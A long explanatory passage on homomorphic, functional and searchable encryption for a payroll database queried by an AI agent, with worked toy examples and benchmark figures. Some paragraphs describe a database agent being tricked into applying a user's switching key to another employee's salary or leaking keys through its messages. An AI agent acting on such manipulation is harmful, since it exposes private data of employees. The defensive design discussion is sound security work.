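Modern schemes avoid this problem by encrypting the result of the comparison too. When the host tests whether Charlie earns more than 100,000, it gets an encrypted 1 or 0, which it can use in further arithmetic but cannot read.

### Adding and multiplying encrypted bits

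Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) allows any computation on ciphertexts. Karthikeyan and colleagues define it by four algorithms:

- **KeyGen**(λ) produces a secret key *sk* for decrypting, a public key *pk* for encrypting, and an evaluation key *evk* for computing.
- **Encrypt**(*pk*, *m*) turns a message *m* into a ciphertext *c*.
- **Eval**(*evk*, *c*, *f*) turns a ciphertext of *m* into a ciphertext of *f*(*m*), for any function *f*.
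- **Decrypt**(*sk*, *c*) recovers the message.

For the payroll, the employer would run KeyGen, keep *sk*, encrypt the salaries and give the host *evk*. The database agent would choose the function, such as the average, and call a tool that runs Eval.

A useless scheme could meet this definition if Eval just attached the instruction "take the average" to the five ciphertexts and left the work to whoever decrypts them. Gentry rules this out in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* by requiring that the result be no larger or harder to decrypt than a fresh ciphertext, however complicated the function is.

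The easiest scheme to follow comes from van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues (2010), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers*. It encrypts one bit at a time, and the secret key is an odd number *p*. To encrypt a bit *m*, the sender picks a small random number *r* and a large random number *q* and computes

*c* = *m* + 2*r* + *pq*.

To decrypt, the key holder divides *c* by *p* and keeps the remainder, *m* + 2*r*, which is called the noise. Dividing the noise by 2 leaves the remainder *m*.

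Suppose *p* is 101. Then 714 = 1 + 2×3 + 101×7 and 510 = 1 + 2×2 + 101×5 both encrypt the bit 1, with noise of 7 and 5. The host can add and multiply them without knowing *p*:

| Ciphertext | Noise | Remainder by 101 | Decrypts to | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 714 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 510 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 714 + 510 = 1,224 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 714 × 510 = 364,140 | 35 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
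| 364,140 × 510 = 185,711,400 | 175 | 74 | 0 | 1 |

Adding two ciphertexts gives the "exclusive or" of their bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Multiplying gives their "and", which is 1 when both are. Together these operations can add numbers. For example, 1 + 1 is 10 in binary, where the product gives the left digit and the sum gives the right. With enough of these steps, the host can add, multiply or compare salaries.

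The last row of the table shows what goes wrong. Addition adds the noise and multiplication multiplies it, so a third factor takes the noise from 35 to 175. That is more than 101, and the remainder is no longer the noise itself but 74, which is even. The bit decrypts to 0 when it should be 1. (In the published scheme the remainder runs from −*p*/2 to *p*/2, so decryption is reliable only while the noise stays below half of *p*. Under that rule 175 becomes −27, which is odd, and the answer is right by luck.)

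The noise also keeps the key secret. Without it, the two ciphertexts would be 707 and 505, and Euclid's method would give their greatest common divisor, 101, which is the key. The noisy ciphertexts, 714 and 510, have a greatest common divisor of 102 instead. An attacker could easily try the neighbouring numbers here, so real keys must be enormous. Gentry suggests noise of λ bits, a key of λ² bits and a multiplier *q* of λ^5 bits. Taken literally with λ = 128, these sizes mean that encrypting a single bit takes over four gigabytes.

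This scheme is impractical for storing a payroll, but practical schemes also add noise to each message and hide both behind a mask that can be removed only with the key. They have the same problem when the noise grows.

### Removing noise without the secret key

The noise limits how many multiplications can follow one another, a number known as the multiplicative depth. Decrypting gets rid of the noise, but the host does not have the key. In 2009 Gentry found a way for the host to decrypt a ciphertext inside a second layer of encryption, which cryptographers call bootstrapping:

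1. The host has a noisy ciphertext of *m* under a first key. It also has a copy of the first secret key, encrypted under a second key.
2. It encrypts the noisy ciphertext again, under the second key.
3. It runs Eval with the decryption procedure itself as the function. This removes the inner layer and the old noise with it.
4. The result is a ciphertext of *m* under the second key, and its only noise comes from step 3.

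Gentry compares this to a jeweller who makes her workers assemble rings inside locked gloveboxes, with gloves that stiffen after a minute. The worker then pushes the box into a second one that already contains the first box's key, unlocks it there and continues with the second box's gloves. This works only if unlocking takes less than a minute. Similarly, a scheme must be able to run its own decryption, and at least one further operation, before the noise gets too large.

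The integer scheme narrowly fails this test because dividing by *p* takes too many successive multiplications. The fix is to publish a long list of numbers in which a small secret subset adds up to 1/*p*, so that decryption needs only a short addition. Security then also depends on nobody finding the subset. Cheon and Stehlé later built an integer scheme that avoids this extra assumption in *Fully Homomophic Encryption over the Integers Revisited*.

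Each refresh also uses up a key, so a long computation would need a long chain of keys. The usual shortcut is to publish a single secret key encrypted under its own public key. Gentry knew of no attack on his scheme that exploits this, but proving that the shortcut is safe is typically hard.

### Whole numbers, approximate numbers and comparisons

Three schemes are in common use. TFHE works on single bits, like the toy scheme, and refreshes the ciphertext after every operation on two bits. BFV works on whole numbers, and CKKS works on approximate decimal numbers. Both can pack thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and operate on all of them at once. *HULK* (Kabra, Widdowson and colleagues, 2026), a method for speeding up encrypted logic, uses settings in which a single BFV ciphertext can hold 32,768 numbers.

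CKKS can easily compute the average salary, because this takes only additions and a multiplication by the known number 1/5. Alice might decrypt 85,000.0001 instead of 85,000, which does no harm. But an approximate match on an employee number would be useless, so *NSHEDB* (Jung, Li and Tseng, 2026), an engine that runs database queries on encrypted tables, uses BFV.

Comparisons are much harder because the host can only add and multiply. Jung and colleagues use Fermat's little theorem to test whether two numbers are equal. If *t* is a prime and *d* is not a multiple of it, then *d*^(*t*−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *t*. The expression 1 − (*x* − *y*)^(*t*−1), modulo *t*, is therefore 1 if *x* and *y* are equal and 0 if they are not. With *t* = 7 and a difference of 3, for example, 3^6 is 729, which is 7 × 104 + 1, so the expression gives 0. With the prime 65,537, which suits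 ciphertexts of 32,768 numbers, the host has to square the difference 16 times in a row, and the noise grows each time.

CKKS approximates the comparison *x* > *y* with a polynomial that is close to 1 when *x* − *y* is positive and close to −1 when it is negative. *Engorgio* (Bian, Pan and colleagues, 2025), another encrypted database, uses polynomials of degree 59 to 1,007. These become unreliable when the two numbers are very close, so comparing salaries that differ by a few cents takes more computation than comparing salaries that differ by thousands.

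A host that can compare encrypted values can also filter them. To average all salaries above 75,000, the host compares each salary with 75,000 and gets five encrypted bits, which are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 for Alice, Bob, Charlie, Dana and Evan. It multiplies each salary by its bit and adds the results, which gives an encrypted 290,000. It also adds the bits, which gives an encrypted 3. Whoever decrypts the two totals divides the first by the second and gets 96,667. The host doesn't learn how many people qualified or who they were.

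Gentry points out that this secrecy requires the host to process every record, because skipping one would reveal that it made no difference to the answer. The host therefore can't use an index to jump straight to the right rows, as an ordinary database would. The size of the answer must not depend on the data either. If someone asks for a list of everyone who earns above 75,000, the host must return a fixed number of entries and fill the unused ones with zeros.

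A user can make a search faster by giving up some privacy. Revealing that the answer lies in a particular 1% of the data cuts the work by a factor of 100. *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU* (2026) uses this approach to search 1.39 billion items. Each query examines only about 65,000 to 110,000 of them, but the server sees which groups of items the query fetches.

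### Passing a result to one asker

The payroll is encrypted under the employer's key, which Alice does not have and should not get. FHE schemes solve this with key switching, which converts a ciphertext under one key into a ciphertext of the same message under another. In the optional encrypted mode that Karthikeyan and colleagues describe, the database agent has a switching key for each user. It computes the average on the ciphertexts and applies Alice's switching key without reading the salaries or the answer. Alice then decrypts the result with her own secret key.

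A switching key works on every ciphertext under the employer's key. If someone tricks the agent into applying Alice's switching key to Charlie's encrypted salary, Alice can read his salary. The wrapper therefore has to choose the switching key from the policy tags, just as it does when the agent works on plaintext.

A switching key also poses a risk because it consists of the employer's secret key, cut into pieces and encrypted under Alice's public key. If Alice gets a copy, she can decrypt the pieces, rebuild the employer's key and read the whole payroll. An agent that might leak should not be able to put the switching key into a message. It is better to keep it inside a tool that the agent can call but not inspect.

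### Control rests with whoever decrypts

FHE hides the data from the host but does not restrict what the host computes. "Return the third salary" is as valid a function as "return the average", and the two encrypted results look alike.

The trick question about Charlie therefore still works. The host computes an encrypted bit *s* that is 1 if Charlie earns over 100,000, and then computes *s* × 90,000 + (1 − *s*) × 70,000. Both steps run on ciphertexts, so neither the agent nor the host learns anything. But if Alice receives the result under her own key, she can still tell whether Charlie earns over 100,000, so the intersection rule is still necessary.

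If Alice holds the secret key for the whole database, she can read anything the agent sends her. If the employer holds it, the employer must decide whether to decrypt a ciphertext that could contain anything. Even the decrypted result may not show whether Alice is permitted to see it, since 120,000 could be an average or Charlie's salary.

Barbosa and Farshim's *Delegatable Homomorphic Encryption with Applications to Secure Outsourcing of Computation* points out that FHE does not protect the data owner if the server and the recipient work together, and does not guarantee that the server computed the right function. That guarantee matters because anyone who can compute on a ciphertext can also tamper with it. A dishonest host could add an encrypted 10,000 to Bob's salary without anyone noticing. Jung and colleagues, like many designers of encrypted databases, assume that the host may try to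 read the data but will follow its instructions.

One remedy is to make the server prove what it did. *Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval Against Malicious Service Providers* (Tremblay Thibault, Killijian and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for private document search in which the server first publishes a short fingerprint of a table of numbers. When a user sends an encrypted query, the server multiplies it by the table and returns the encrypted result with a short proof that it used exactly that table. The user checks the proof before decrypting, because a user who decrypts a corrupted result may react in a way the server can see, such as asking again, and so reveal something about the contents.

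Here the server can read the documents, and only the query is secret. The same tool might serve a payroll with the roles reversed. The table would hold the approved functions, with a row of five 1s for the total, and the encrypted list would hold the salaries. The employer would decrypt only results that came with a valid proof. The document search took one to three minutes of server time per query for a collection the size of a clinical reference work. That gives some idea of how long proofs take, although a payroll would be far smaller.

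The data owner can also split the decryption key into *n* shares, so that decrypting requires at least *t* of them. The employer and a staff representative could each hold one of two shares, so that both would have to agree to decrypt any result. *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (Yao, Barahimi and Ravi, 2026) uses shares to let an agent judge documents before paying for them. The agent computes a relevance score on the seller's encrypted document and partly decrypts it. The seller finishes the decryption and checks that the result reveals only a score before letting the agent see it.

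Splitting the key protects against a single thief or compromised agent. It is weaker against a disguised request, because the people holding the key shares see only a number. With a proof of which function produced that number, they would know what they were approving.

Barbosa and Farshim build the restriction into the encryption. An authority gives the server a token for each function it approves, and the server can compute only those functions on the data. In their example, a hospital will share patient records with a research institute only if the institute learns only certain statistics. If the authority is honest, the restriction holds even when the institute and the server collude.

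The construction puts functional encryption, whose keys each reveal one chosen function of the data, inside a layer of FHE. The sender encrypts the data together with a secret checking key. The server uses the token to compute the result and a code that depends on both the result and the checking key. Both outputs stay encrypted under the outer layer, so the server can't read them. The recipient decrypts the result and uses the code to check that it is genuine. This covers both gaps, but running functional decryption inside FHE greatly increases the already heavy computation.

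### Seconds, minutes and gigabytes

Karthikeyan and colleagues timed CKKS on a rented Amazon server with four virtual processors and 32 GiB of memory. They used OpenFHE, a free software library, at its 128-bit security setting, and allowed for 30 successive multiplications in comparisons and one in sums. Sorting 50 numbers took about 150 seconds, compared with a few millionths of a second for an ordinary program.

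Their sorting method compares every number with every other at once. This keeps the multiplicative depth low but requires about 2,500 comparisons for 50 numbers. They also tried TFHE, which is usually faster for a single logical operation, and found it about ten times slower on a list of 64.

The server was small, and few payroll questions involve sorting. The time it takes to answer a question depends heavily on which operations are required. Kabra and colleagues put encrypted multiplications and table lookups at 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than the same work on plaintext, but encrypted additions are orders of magnitude faster. Computing the average salary requires only additions and one multiplication by a known number, so it should be quick even on modest hardware. Finding who earns the most requires comparisons and is far slower.

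The host can avoid some multiplications. To check whether all five employees earn over 60,000, it would normally compare each salary with 60,000 and multiply the five resulting encrypted bits. Kabra and colleagues instead add the bits and apply a polynomial that gives 1 only if the total is 5. With eight bits, this takes three multiplications instead of seven. Their method more than doubled the average speed of healthcare applications, but it made six typical database queries only 1% to 31% faster, because the comparisons that produce the bits take most of the time.

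Encrypted databases have nonetheless become much faster. According to Bian and colleagues, an earlier system called HE3DB took nearly two days to sort 4,096 records. Their system sorts 65 to 687 times faster than its predecessors. On a 48-core processor with 10,000 rows, it answers an ordinary query in under 3 seconds and a query that also searches by similarity, for example among images, in under 75 seconds. These times are amortised, meaning that they are averaged over work done together, so a single query run alone may take longer.

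Jung and colleagues got most of their speed by avoiding bootstrapping, the refresh step that took up to 90% of the running time in earlier encrypted databases. They cite a measurement of 44 seconds to refresh 32,768 numbers in CKKS. Their engine plans each query to keep the multiplicative depth low. It often filters out unwanted rows late, because filtering early, as ordinary databases do, can use up the noise allowance and force a refresh. The engine ran a standard set of business queries 20 to 1,370 times faster than earlier encrypted systems.

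It also needs much less storage. Encryption makes the data 28 times larger, compared with about 8,000 times for databases that encrypt every bit separately.

All these speed-ups are relative to other encrypted databases. An ordinary database usually answers a simple query over 10,000 rows in a few milliseconds, so even an amortised 3 seconds is roughly a thousand times slower. Better hardware narrows the gap. A single TFHE operation on two bits takes about 5 milliseconds on a modern processor, and Jung and colleagues note that graphics chips and specialised hardware are faster.

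A wait of a few seconds is tolerable for a payroll of five people, or even 10,000, because the language model often takes that long to write its reply. This holds only if the model runs unencrypted and picks the function from the column headings. Running the model on encrypted text takes far more computation.

### The mathematical problems behind the secrecy

If the only questions are about totals and averages, the employer does not need FHE. Paillier encryption, which Pascal Paillier published in 1999, lets the host add two encrypted numbers but not multiply them. The public key is a number *n*, the product of two large secret primes, and the ciphertext of *m* is (1 + *n*)^*m* × *r*^*n* mod *n*², where *r* is random. Multiplying two ciphertexts adds the exponents, and so adds the messages. The host multiplies the five encrypted salaries and gets an encryption of their total, 425,000. Noise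 does not build up in the ciphertexts as it does in FHE, so no bootstrapping is needed.

Anyone who can factor *n* can decrypt everything. In 2020 the record for factoring a number from the public RSA challenge was 829 bits, and PostQuantum.com reported in September 2026 that the record had reached 896.

A 1,024-bit Paillier key is therefore too short for salaries that must stay secret for years. Breaking a 2,048-bit key with the best known factoring method on ordinary computers is usually estimated to take about a billion times more work, so better engineering alone will not make it practical soon. A large quantum computer would break the key, using a fast factoring method known since 1994.

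The security of BFV, CKKS and TFHE depends on the difficulty of a different problem, called learning with errors. The problem is to recover a secret list of numbers from many equations, each giving a slightly wrong weighted sum of those numbers. School algebra would be enough if the sums were exact, but with the errors, nobody knows a practical way to do it for long lists, even with a quantum computer. Geometrically, the task is to find a nearby point in a lattice, a regular grid in hundreds of dimensions or more. BFV and CKKS use a version with extra structure, which makes them much faster but might also give an attacker something to exploit.

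The toy scheme's security depends on how hard it is to find *p* from numbers that are nearly multiples of it. Cheon and Stehlé proved that, with suitable settings, anyone who could find such a hidden divisor efficiently could also solve learning with errors.

None of these problems has been proved hard. The evidence that they are hard is that many people have tried and failed to solve them. Designers choose key sizes that keep the best known attacks out of reach, and for FHE this choice also determines how much computation is needed. Ciphertexts consist of numbers below some limit *Q*. A larger *Q* leaves room for more noise, and therefore more multiplications, but it makes the encryption easier to break unless the ciphertexts are also longer. Kabra and colleagues follow a published standard that allows a *Q* of up to 881 bits for 128-bit security when ciphertexts are long enough to hold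 32,768 numbers.

If attacks improve, the employer can encrypt the payroll again with larger keys, though this makes queries slower. Re-encrypting doesn't protect copies that a thief or a dishonest host has already made. Salaries from 2026 may not matter much in 2046, but exposing medical records from the same kind of database could still harm people.

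## Issuing keys and search tokens for approved questions only

With fully homomorphic encryption, whoever holds the decryption key decides which results to decrypt. The owner can instead decide in advance by issuing a key that reveals only approved results. The employer gives the database agent a key that computes the average salary from the encrypted payroll and reveals nothing else. Anyone who tricks the agent or steals the key learns only that average, which everyone is allowed to know.

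Unlike *AgentCrypt*'s Level 3 agent, an agent that has only a key for the average never has a salary to leak. But the owner must choose the permitted questions, and the agent can't answer any others.

### Keys that reveal one function of the data

In 2011 Boneh, Sahai and Waters, in *Functional Encryption*, gave the idea a general definition. It has four algorithms:

- **Setup**(λ) produces a public key *pk* and a master secret key *mk*.
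- **KeyGen**(*mk*, *f*) produces a key *sk*_*f* for one function *f*.
- **Encrypt**(*pk*, *x*) turns the data *x* into a ciphertext *c*.
- **Decrypt**(*sk*_*f*, *c*) returns *f*(*x*).

Identity-based encryption is a special case. Its data is an identity paired with a message, and its function returns the message if the identity matches the one in the key.

Functional encryption differs from fully homomorphic encryption mainly in that the key holder can read the result. *Functional Encryption* (Boneh, Sahai and Waters, 2012), a later article for a wider readership, gives the example of a filter that must stop spam without reading the mail. With fully homomorphic encryption, the filter can compute an encrypted result and attach it to the message, but it cannot block spam because it cannot read that result. With a functional key for the spam test, the filter learns whether the message is spam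 and nothing else about it.

A database agent benefits in the same way. It can compare the average with last year's and write a sentence about it, but it couldn't use an encrypted average until somebody decrypted it. However, any answer the agent can read enters its working context, so Alice should keep her key for Bob's salary in her own software.

Boneh and colleagues first define security by adapting the guessing game. The attacker may now also hold functional keys, so the attacker's two sets of data must give the same result under every one of them. This test is too weak for some functions. Suppose everyone may see a code that is different for every possible payroll, and nobody can work out the salaries from it. The attacker can then never find a pair of different payrolls that meets the requirement, so even a scheme that published the salaries unencrypted would pass.

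In the stronger definition, which resembles the comparison with an ideal party, a simulator receives only the approved results. Boneh and colleagues prove that no scheme can fully meet their version of this definition without an idealised hash function, a scrambling function whose outputs are treated as perfectly random. Some schemes can meet it when such a function is assumed.

### The total of an encrypted payroll

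Weighted sums are the easiest functions to support. *Simple Functional Encryption Schemes for Inner Products* (Abdalla, Bourse and colleagues, 2015) describes how to encrypt a list of numbers *x*₁, *x*₂, ... so that a key for the weights *y*₁, *y*₂, ... reveals only *x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ + ..., called the inner product. One of the paper's examples is a course grade in which tests count for 60%, quizzes for 30% and a project for 10%. If the numbers are five salaries, a key for the weights (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) reveals the payroll total.

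The scheme uses a mathematical group in which raising a fixed element *g* to a power is easy, but recovering the power from the result (finding the discrete logarithm) is impractical unless the power is small.

1. The employer picks a secret number for each employee, *s*₁ to *s*₅, and publishes *g*^*s*₁ to *g*^*s*₅ as the public key.
2. To encrypt the payroll, the employer picks a fresh random number *r* and publishes *g*^*r*. For each employee *i* it also publishes *g*^(*rs*ᵢ + *x*ᵢ), where *x*ᵢ is the salary.
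3. The key for the total is the sum of the five secrets.
4. The key holder multiplies the five salary ciphertexts, which adds their exponents. Raising *g*^*r* to the power of the key gives the combined mask, and dividing by that leaves *g* to the power of the total.

Suppose *r* is 7 and salaries are in thousands. Real secrets would be numbers of about 77 digits, but small ones show the arithmetic:

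| Employee | Secret *s* | Salary *x* | Mask 7 × *s* | Exponent in the ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 90 | 21 | 111 |
| Bob | 8 | 70 | 56 | 126 |
| Charlie | 5 | 120 | 35 | 155 |
| Dana | 11 | 80 | 77 | 157 |
| Evan | 6 | 65 | 42 | 107 |
| Total | 33 | 425 | 231 | 656 |

The key is 33. Multiplying the ciphertexts gives *g*^656, raising *g*^7 to the power 33 gives *g*^231, and dividing the first result by the second gives *g*^425. The agent finds 425 by trying small powers of *g*, so the total is 425,000 and the average is 85,000. If the payroll were in single dollars instead of thousands, a standard shortcut could still search a million possible totals in about 2,000 steps.

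The masks hide the individual salaries because nobody knows a practical way to tell *g*^(*rs*) from a random element of the group, given *g*^*r* and *g*^*s*. A large quantum computer could do it, so Abdalla and colleagues also describe a version based on learning with errors, the problem behind most fully homomorphic encryption. Their proof covers only attackers who choose their two test payrolls before seeing the public key. Agrawal, Libert and Stehlé later removed this restriction in *Fully Secure Functional Encryption for Inner Products, from Standard Assumptions*.

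The scheme needs little storage or computation. A ciphertext has one group element per employee and one more for *g*^*r*, so an encrypted payroll of 10,000 people takes about 320 kilobytes on a common elliptic curve. Summing the payroll requires 10,000 group multiplications, which should take a fraction of a second.

The employer can support more statistics by encrypting more columns. If it adds a column containing the square of each salary, a second key gives the sum of the squares, and the two sums give the standard deviation, about 19,500. But no set of weights gives the highest salary or the number of people above 75,000, because these questions require comparisons.

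### Harmless keys that reveal every salary together

Suppose the employer gives out five keys, each for the average of four people. None of them reveals anybody's salary. The totals behind the averages, in thousands, are:

| Person left out | Weights | Total of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | (0, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 335 |
| Bob | (1, 0, 1, 1, 1) | 355 |
| Charlie | (1, 1, 0, 1, 1) | 305 |
| Dana | (1, 1, 1, 0, 1) | 345 |
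| Evan | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) | 360 |

These totals add up to 1,700. Each salary appears in four of them, so the sum of all the salaries is a quarter of that, or 425. Subtracting the third line from 425 gives Charlie's salary, 120, and subtracting each of the other lines gives everyone else's.

The same happens with any five keys whose weights are linearly independent, meaning that no key's weights are a combination of the others'. The approved results determine the salaries, so no encryption could give out the results and still hide the salaries. Abdalla and colleagues point out that this is therefore not a weakness of their scheme.

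Limiting the number of keys to four would not be enough, because two keys, one for the full total and one for the total without Charlie, reveal Charlie's salary. Before issuing a key, the employer should check whether its weights can be combined with those already issued to give a 1 for one employee and a 0 for everybody else. This is a routine calculation in linear algebra, even for thousands of employees.

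A single key can also reveal every salary if its weights are chosen badly. With the weights 1, 1,000, 1,000,000 and so on, the sum is 65,080,120,070,090, which is all five salaries side by side in reverse order. Finding a power that large takes tens of millions of steps, which a laptop can manage. This key would pass the check on combinations, so the employer should also allow only plain totals over fixed groups, or use keys that return noisy answers.

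A functional key also works on any data later encrypted under the same public key. The holder of the key for the payroll total can therefore follow that total from month to month without asking anyone. This is convenient for an agent, but as with the averaging tool, a change in the total can reveal one person's pay.

### When key holders work together

Alice might have the key for the total of all salaries, and Dana the key for the total without Charlie's. Together they can find Charlie's salary by subtracting one total from the other, which neither can do alone. The definition of security therefore treats all the key holders as a single attacker, who is allowed to learn every result their keys reveal.

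Encryption can prevent a different kind of collusion. Suppose a sender wants only US citizens over 30 to read a message, and encrypts it first for one group and then for the other. A 25-year-old citizen and a 40-year-old non-citizen could each remove one layer and read the message together. Boneh and colleagues describe the solution as colouring the keys. Each person's keys all contain the same random value, which differs from person to person, and decryption fails if someone combines keys with different values.

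Colouring does not help with the payroll totals because Alice and Dana can each decrypt their own total and then together subtract one from the other. So the employer has to judge the whole set of keys that might end up together.

A shared database agent with a key for every approved answer could read the whole payroll, because each salary is an approved answer for at least one user. Anyone who took control of the agent could read it too. The agent should therefore have only the keys that every user may have, and users such as Alice should keep their other keys themselves.

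She can still delegate part of her access. Boneh and colleagues give the example of a medical researcher who can read raw records and gives a student a key that reveals only averages. In the inner-product scheme, Alice can add 3, her own key, to 8, her key for Bob's salary, to get 11, a key for the total of the two salaries. She can give this key to an agent without involving the employer.

### Keys for any function

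Boneh and colleagues said the field's grand challenge was to construct keys for every practical function. In 2013, Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed a candidate construction that used program obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it still runs but nobody can learn anything useful from its code. The functional key is an obfuscated program that decrypts the payroll, computes the answer and returns only the answer. Without obfuscation, Alice could read the decryption key in the program's code.

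Researchers later broke many of the early candidates for obfuscation. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai found a construction based on better-studied mathematical problems, which greatly strengthened the case that obfuscation is possible. But obfuscation still takes too much computation to be practical. The usual construction processes the program's input one bit at a time, and at every stage a functional key has to carry out the encryption for the next stage. In 2015 Abdalla and colleagues called the general schemes "far from being practical". This is still true in 2026, so an employer cannot buy a database that issues keys for arbitrary functions.

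A much simpler method, which Boneh and colleagues call the brute-force construction, works for a short list of questions. The owner makes an ordinary key pair for each approved question, computes all the answers when encrypting the database, and encrypts each answer under that question's public key. The payroll would become separately encrypted answers for the five salaries, the average and perhaps the highest salary. This method works for any function, including those that need comparisons.

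In the brute-force construction, the ciphertext grows with the number of questions, and the owner has to know the questions when encrypting. Real functional encryption avoids both limits. A hospital can encrypt its records today and issue a key next year for a statistic nobody has thought of yet. This advantage is small for a payroll, since the employer has the plaintext and can encrypt a new answer whenever it approves another question. The brute-force construction is the better choice for a payroll, and it is close to what *AgentCrypt* does with tags and approved tools.

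### Finding rows with a search token

To answer many questions, the agent must first find the right rows. A functional key can do this with an inner product that equals zero only for a match. Suppose the agent may find people in departments 2, 3 and 5, and *a* is an employee's department code. The polynomial (*a* − 2)(*a* − 3)(*a* − 5), or *a*³ − 10*a*² + 31*a* − 30, is zero for exactly those three codes. The owner encrypts the list (1, *a*, *a*², *a*³) for each employee and issues a key for the weights (−30, 31, −10, 1). The key reveals whether the weighted sum is zero, but not which department the employee is in.

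The server has to run this test on every row, which is slow in a large database. Searchable encryption is much faster because it uses an encrypted index. Structured encryption extends the idea from lists of keywords to other data structures, such as tables and graphs. Suppose the payroll also has a department column, with Alice and Bob in sales and the other three in engineering. A basic scheme, which David Cash and colleagues published in 2014, works like this:

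1. **Setup.** The employer encrypts each row with randomised encryption. It has a secret key *K* and a function *F* whose output looks random to anyone without the key. It computes *t* = *F*(*K*, "sales"), encrypts the row numbers 1 and 2, and stores them at the addresses *F*(*t*, 1) and *F*(*t*, 2). It does the same for engineering, and sends the host all five entries in mixed order.
2. **Query token.** To search for sales, the employer's software sends the host *t*.
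3. **Search.** The host computes *F*(*t*, 1) and *F*(*t*, 2) and finds an entry at each address. It finds nothing at *F*(*t*, 3), so it stops. It uses *t* to decrypt the two row numbers and returns those rows, still encrypted.
4. **Decryption.** The employer's software decrypts the rows.

The work depends on the number of matches and hardly at all on the size of the database. The host never learns that the search was for sales, and it cannot make a token for engineering because it does not have *K*.

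But it does learn, before any search, that the index has five entries. After this search, it also learns that rows 1 and 2 have some value in common, and it will recognise *t* if the same search is repeated. A list of everything it learns is called the scheme's leakage profile. The proof that the list is complete again uses a simulator, which receives only the items on the list.

The profile deliberately allows some leakage in exchange for performance. MongoDB's Cryptography Research Group, which designs encrypted search for the company's database, describes practical schemes as a balance between the two. The proof limits what the host sees but does not show that this information is harmless, and attackers have recovered data from the leakage that some published profiles allow.

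### Restricting the person who searches

The basic scheme protects the data from the host but not from whoever queries it. Anyone with *K* can make a token for any word, so an agent with *K* could search the whole payroll. To limit what the agent can search, someone else must hold *K* and decide which tokens to issue.

The problem first arose in private information retrieval, which lets a user fetch an item from a database without revealing which one. Sending the user the entire database would fully protect the user's privacy, but it would give the owner's data no protection. *Protecting Data Privacy in Private Information Retrieval Schemes* (Gertner, Ishai and colleagues, 1999) added the requirement that the user learn only one bit of the data per request. *Outsourced Private Information Retrieval with Pricing and Access Control* (Huang, 2013) describes a version for rented servers, in which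 the owner can set a price and permissions for each record and then go offline.

*Outsourced Symmetric Private Information Retrieval* (Jarecki, Jutla and colleagues, 2013) does the same for searches that combine several conditions, such as "in sales and hired since 2020". Alice's software sends the query to the owner, who checks it against the permissions and returns a token. The server can verify that the token came from the owner before running the search. If Alice alters the token to search for something else, the token stops working.

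In a stricter version, the owner approves a query knowing which columns it uses but not the value Alice is searching for. Her software and the owner's compute the token together. This keeps Alice's interests private from her employer, but the employer cannot enforce permissions that depend on the value, such as allowing a search for Bob's name and refusing one for Charlie's. The design assumes that the owner and the server do not pool what they see.

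In 2014 the same group, with Cash as first author, reported running these protocols, including searches that the owner delegates to others, on an artificial census database of 100 million records. The time for a query with several conditions depends mainly on how many records match the rarest condition.

*Blind Seer*, which Vasilis Pappas and colleagues presented in 2014, also handled 100 million records, totaling 10 terabytes. Its index is a tree in which each branching point has an encrypted summary of the words in the records below. The asker's computer and the index server search the tree together, skipping every branch whose summary does not match. They use a method that lets two computers evaluate a function without showing each other their inputs. Many queries took 1.2 to 3 times as long as in MySQL, an ordinary unencrypted database, although some took much longer.

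The permission check in *Blind Seer* is part of the same joint computation, so a forbidden query looks almost the same as one that finds nothing, and Alice cannot learn anything from being refused. But a database agent cannot distinguish the two cases either, and might wrongly tell her that the company has no employee called Charlie. The agent's wrapper should use the same neutral wording for both cases, such as "no result that you may see".

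### CryptDB and its layers

CryptDB, the best-known early encrypted database, did not restrict the asker in this way. Raluca Ada Popa and colleagues at MIT presented it in 2011. It let existing applications use an ordinary database server on encrypted data through a proxy, a program that sat between the application and the server. The proxy held the keys, rewrote each query and decrypted the results.

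CryptDB stored several encrypted copies of a column, some of them with layers of encryption. The outer layer was randomised and revealed nothing. The layer beneath it was deterministic, which let the server match equal values. Another copy had an order-preserving layer, so the server could sort values. A separate copy encrypted with Paillier let the server compute sums.

The proxy released the key to a layer only when a query required it. If someone asked for all salaries above 75,000, the proxy sent the server the key to the outer layer of the order-preserving copy, and the server removed that layer from the whole column. From that one query onward, the server could see that Evan earned the least, followed by Bob, Dana, Alice and Charlie.

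CryptDB reduced the number of queries the server could handle by 26% on a standard business test, far less than fully homomorphic encryption would. But later researchers showed how much an attacker can recover from columns in the deterministic and order-preserving layers, and newer systems avoid storing data in these forms.

### MongoDB's Queryable Encryption in late 2026

MongoDB, a database that stores records as documents with named fields, offers structured encryption called Queryable Encryption. According to MongoDB's *Queryable Encryption Features*, a software driver in the customer's application fetches the keys from a separate key service and encrypts the searched values before sending the query. The server searches without decrypting, and the driver decrypts the results. Equal values have different ciphertexts, unlike in CryptDB's deterministic layer.

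With version 9.0, released on 29 September 2026, MongoDB (2026) made searches for the beginning, end or middle of an encrypted text generally available. Administrators cannot raise the built-in limits on searches for the middle of a text, and the new searches do not work on data that customers encrypted for the MongoDB 8.2 preview. The full list of searches is still short:

| Search on an encrypted field | Supported in version 9.0 |
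|---|---|
| Equal to a given value | Yes, for most data types |
| Within a range | Yes, for numbers and dates |
| Text that begins with, ends with or contains given characters | Yes |
| General text patterns (regular expressions) | No |
| One encrypted field compared with another | No |
| Tables joined on an encrypted field | No |

The owner has to choose the type of search for each field in advance. If the owner doesn't choose one, the field is encrypted but nobody can search it, according to MongoDB's *Supported Operations for Queryable Encryption*. None of the search types can add encrypted numbers, so the application has to fetch and decrypt all five salaries to compute the average.

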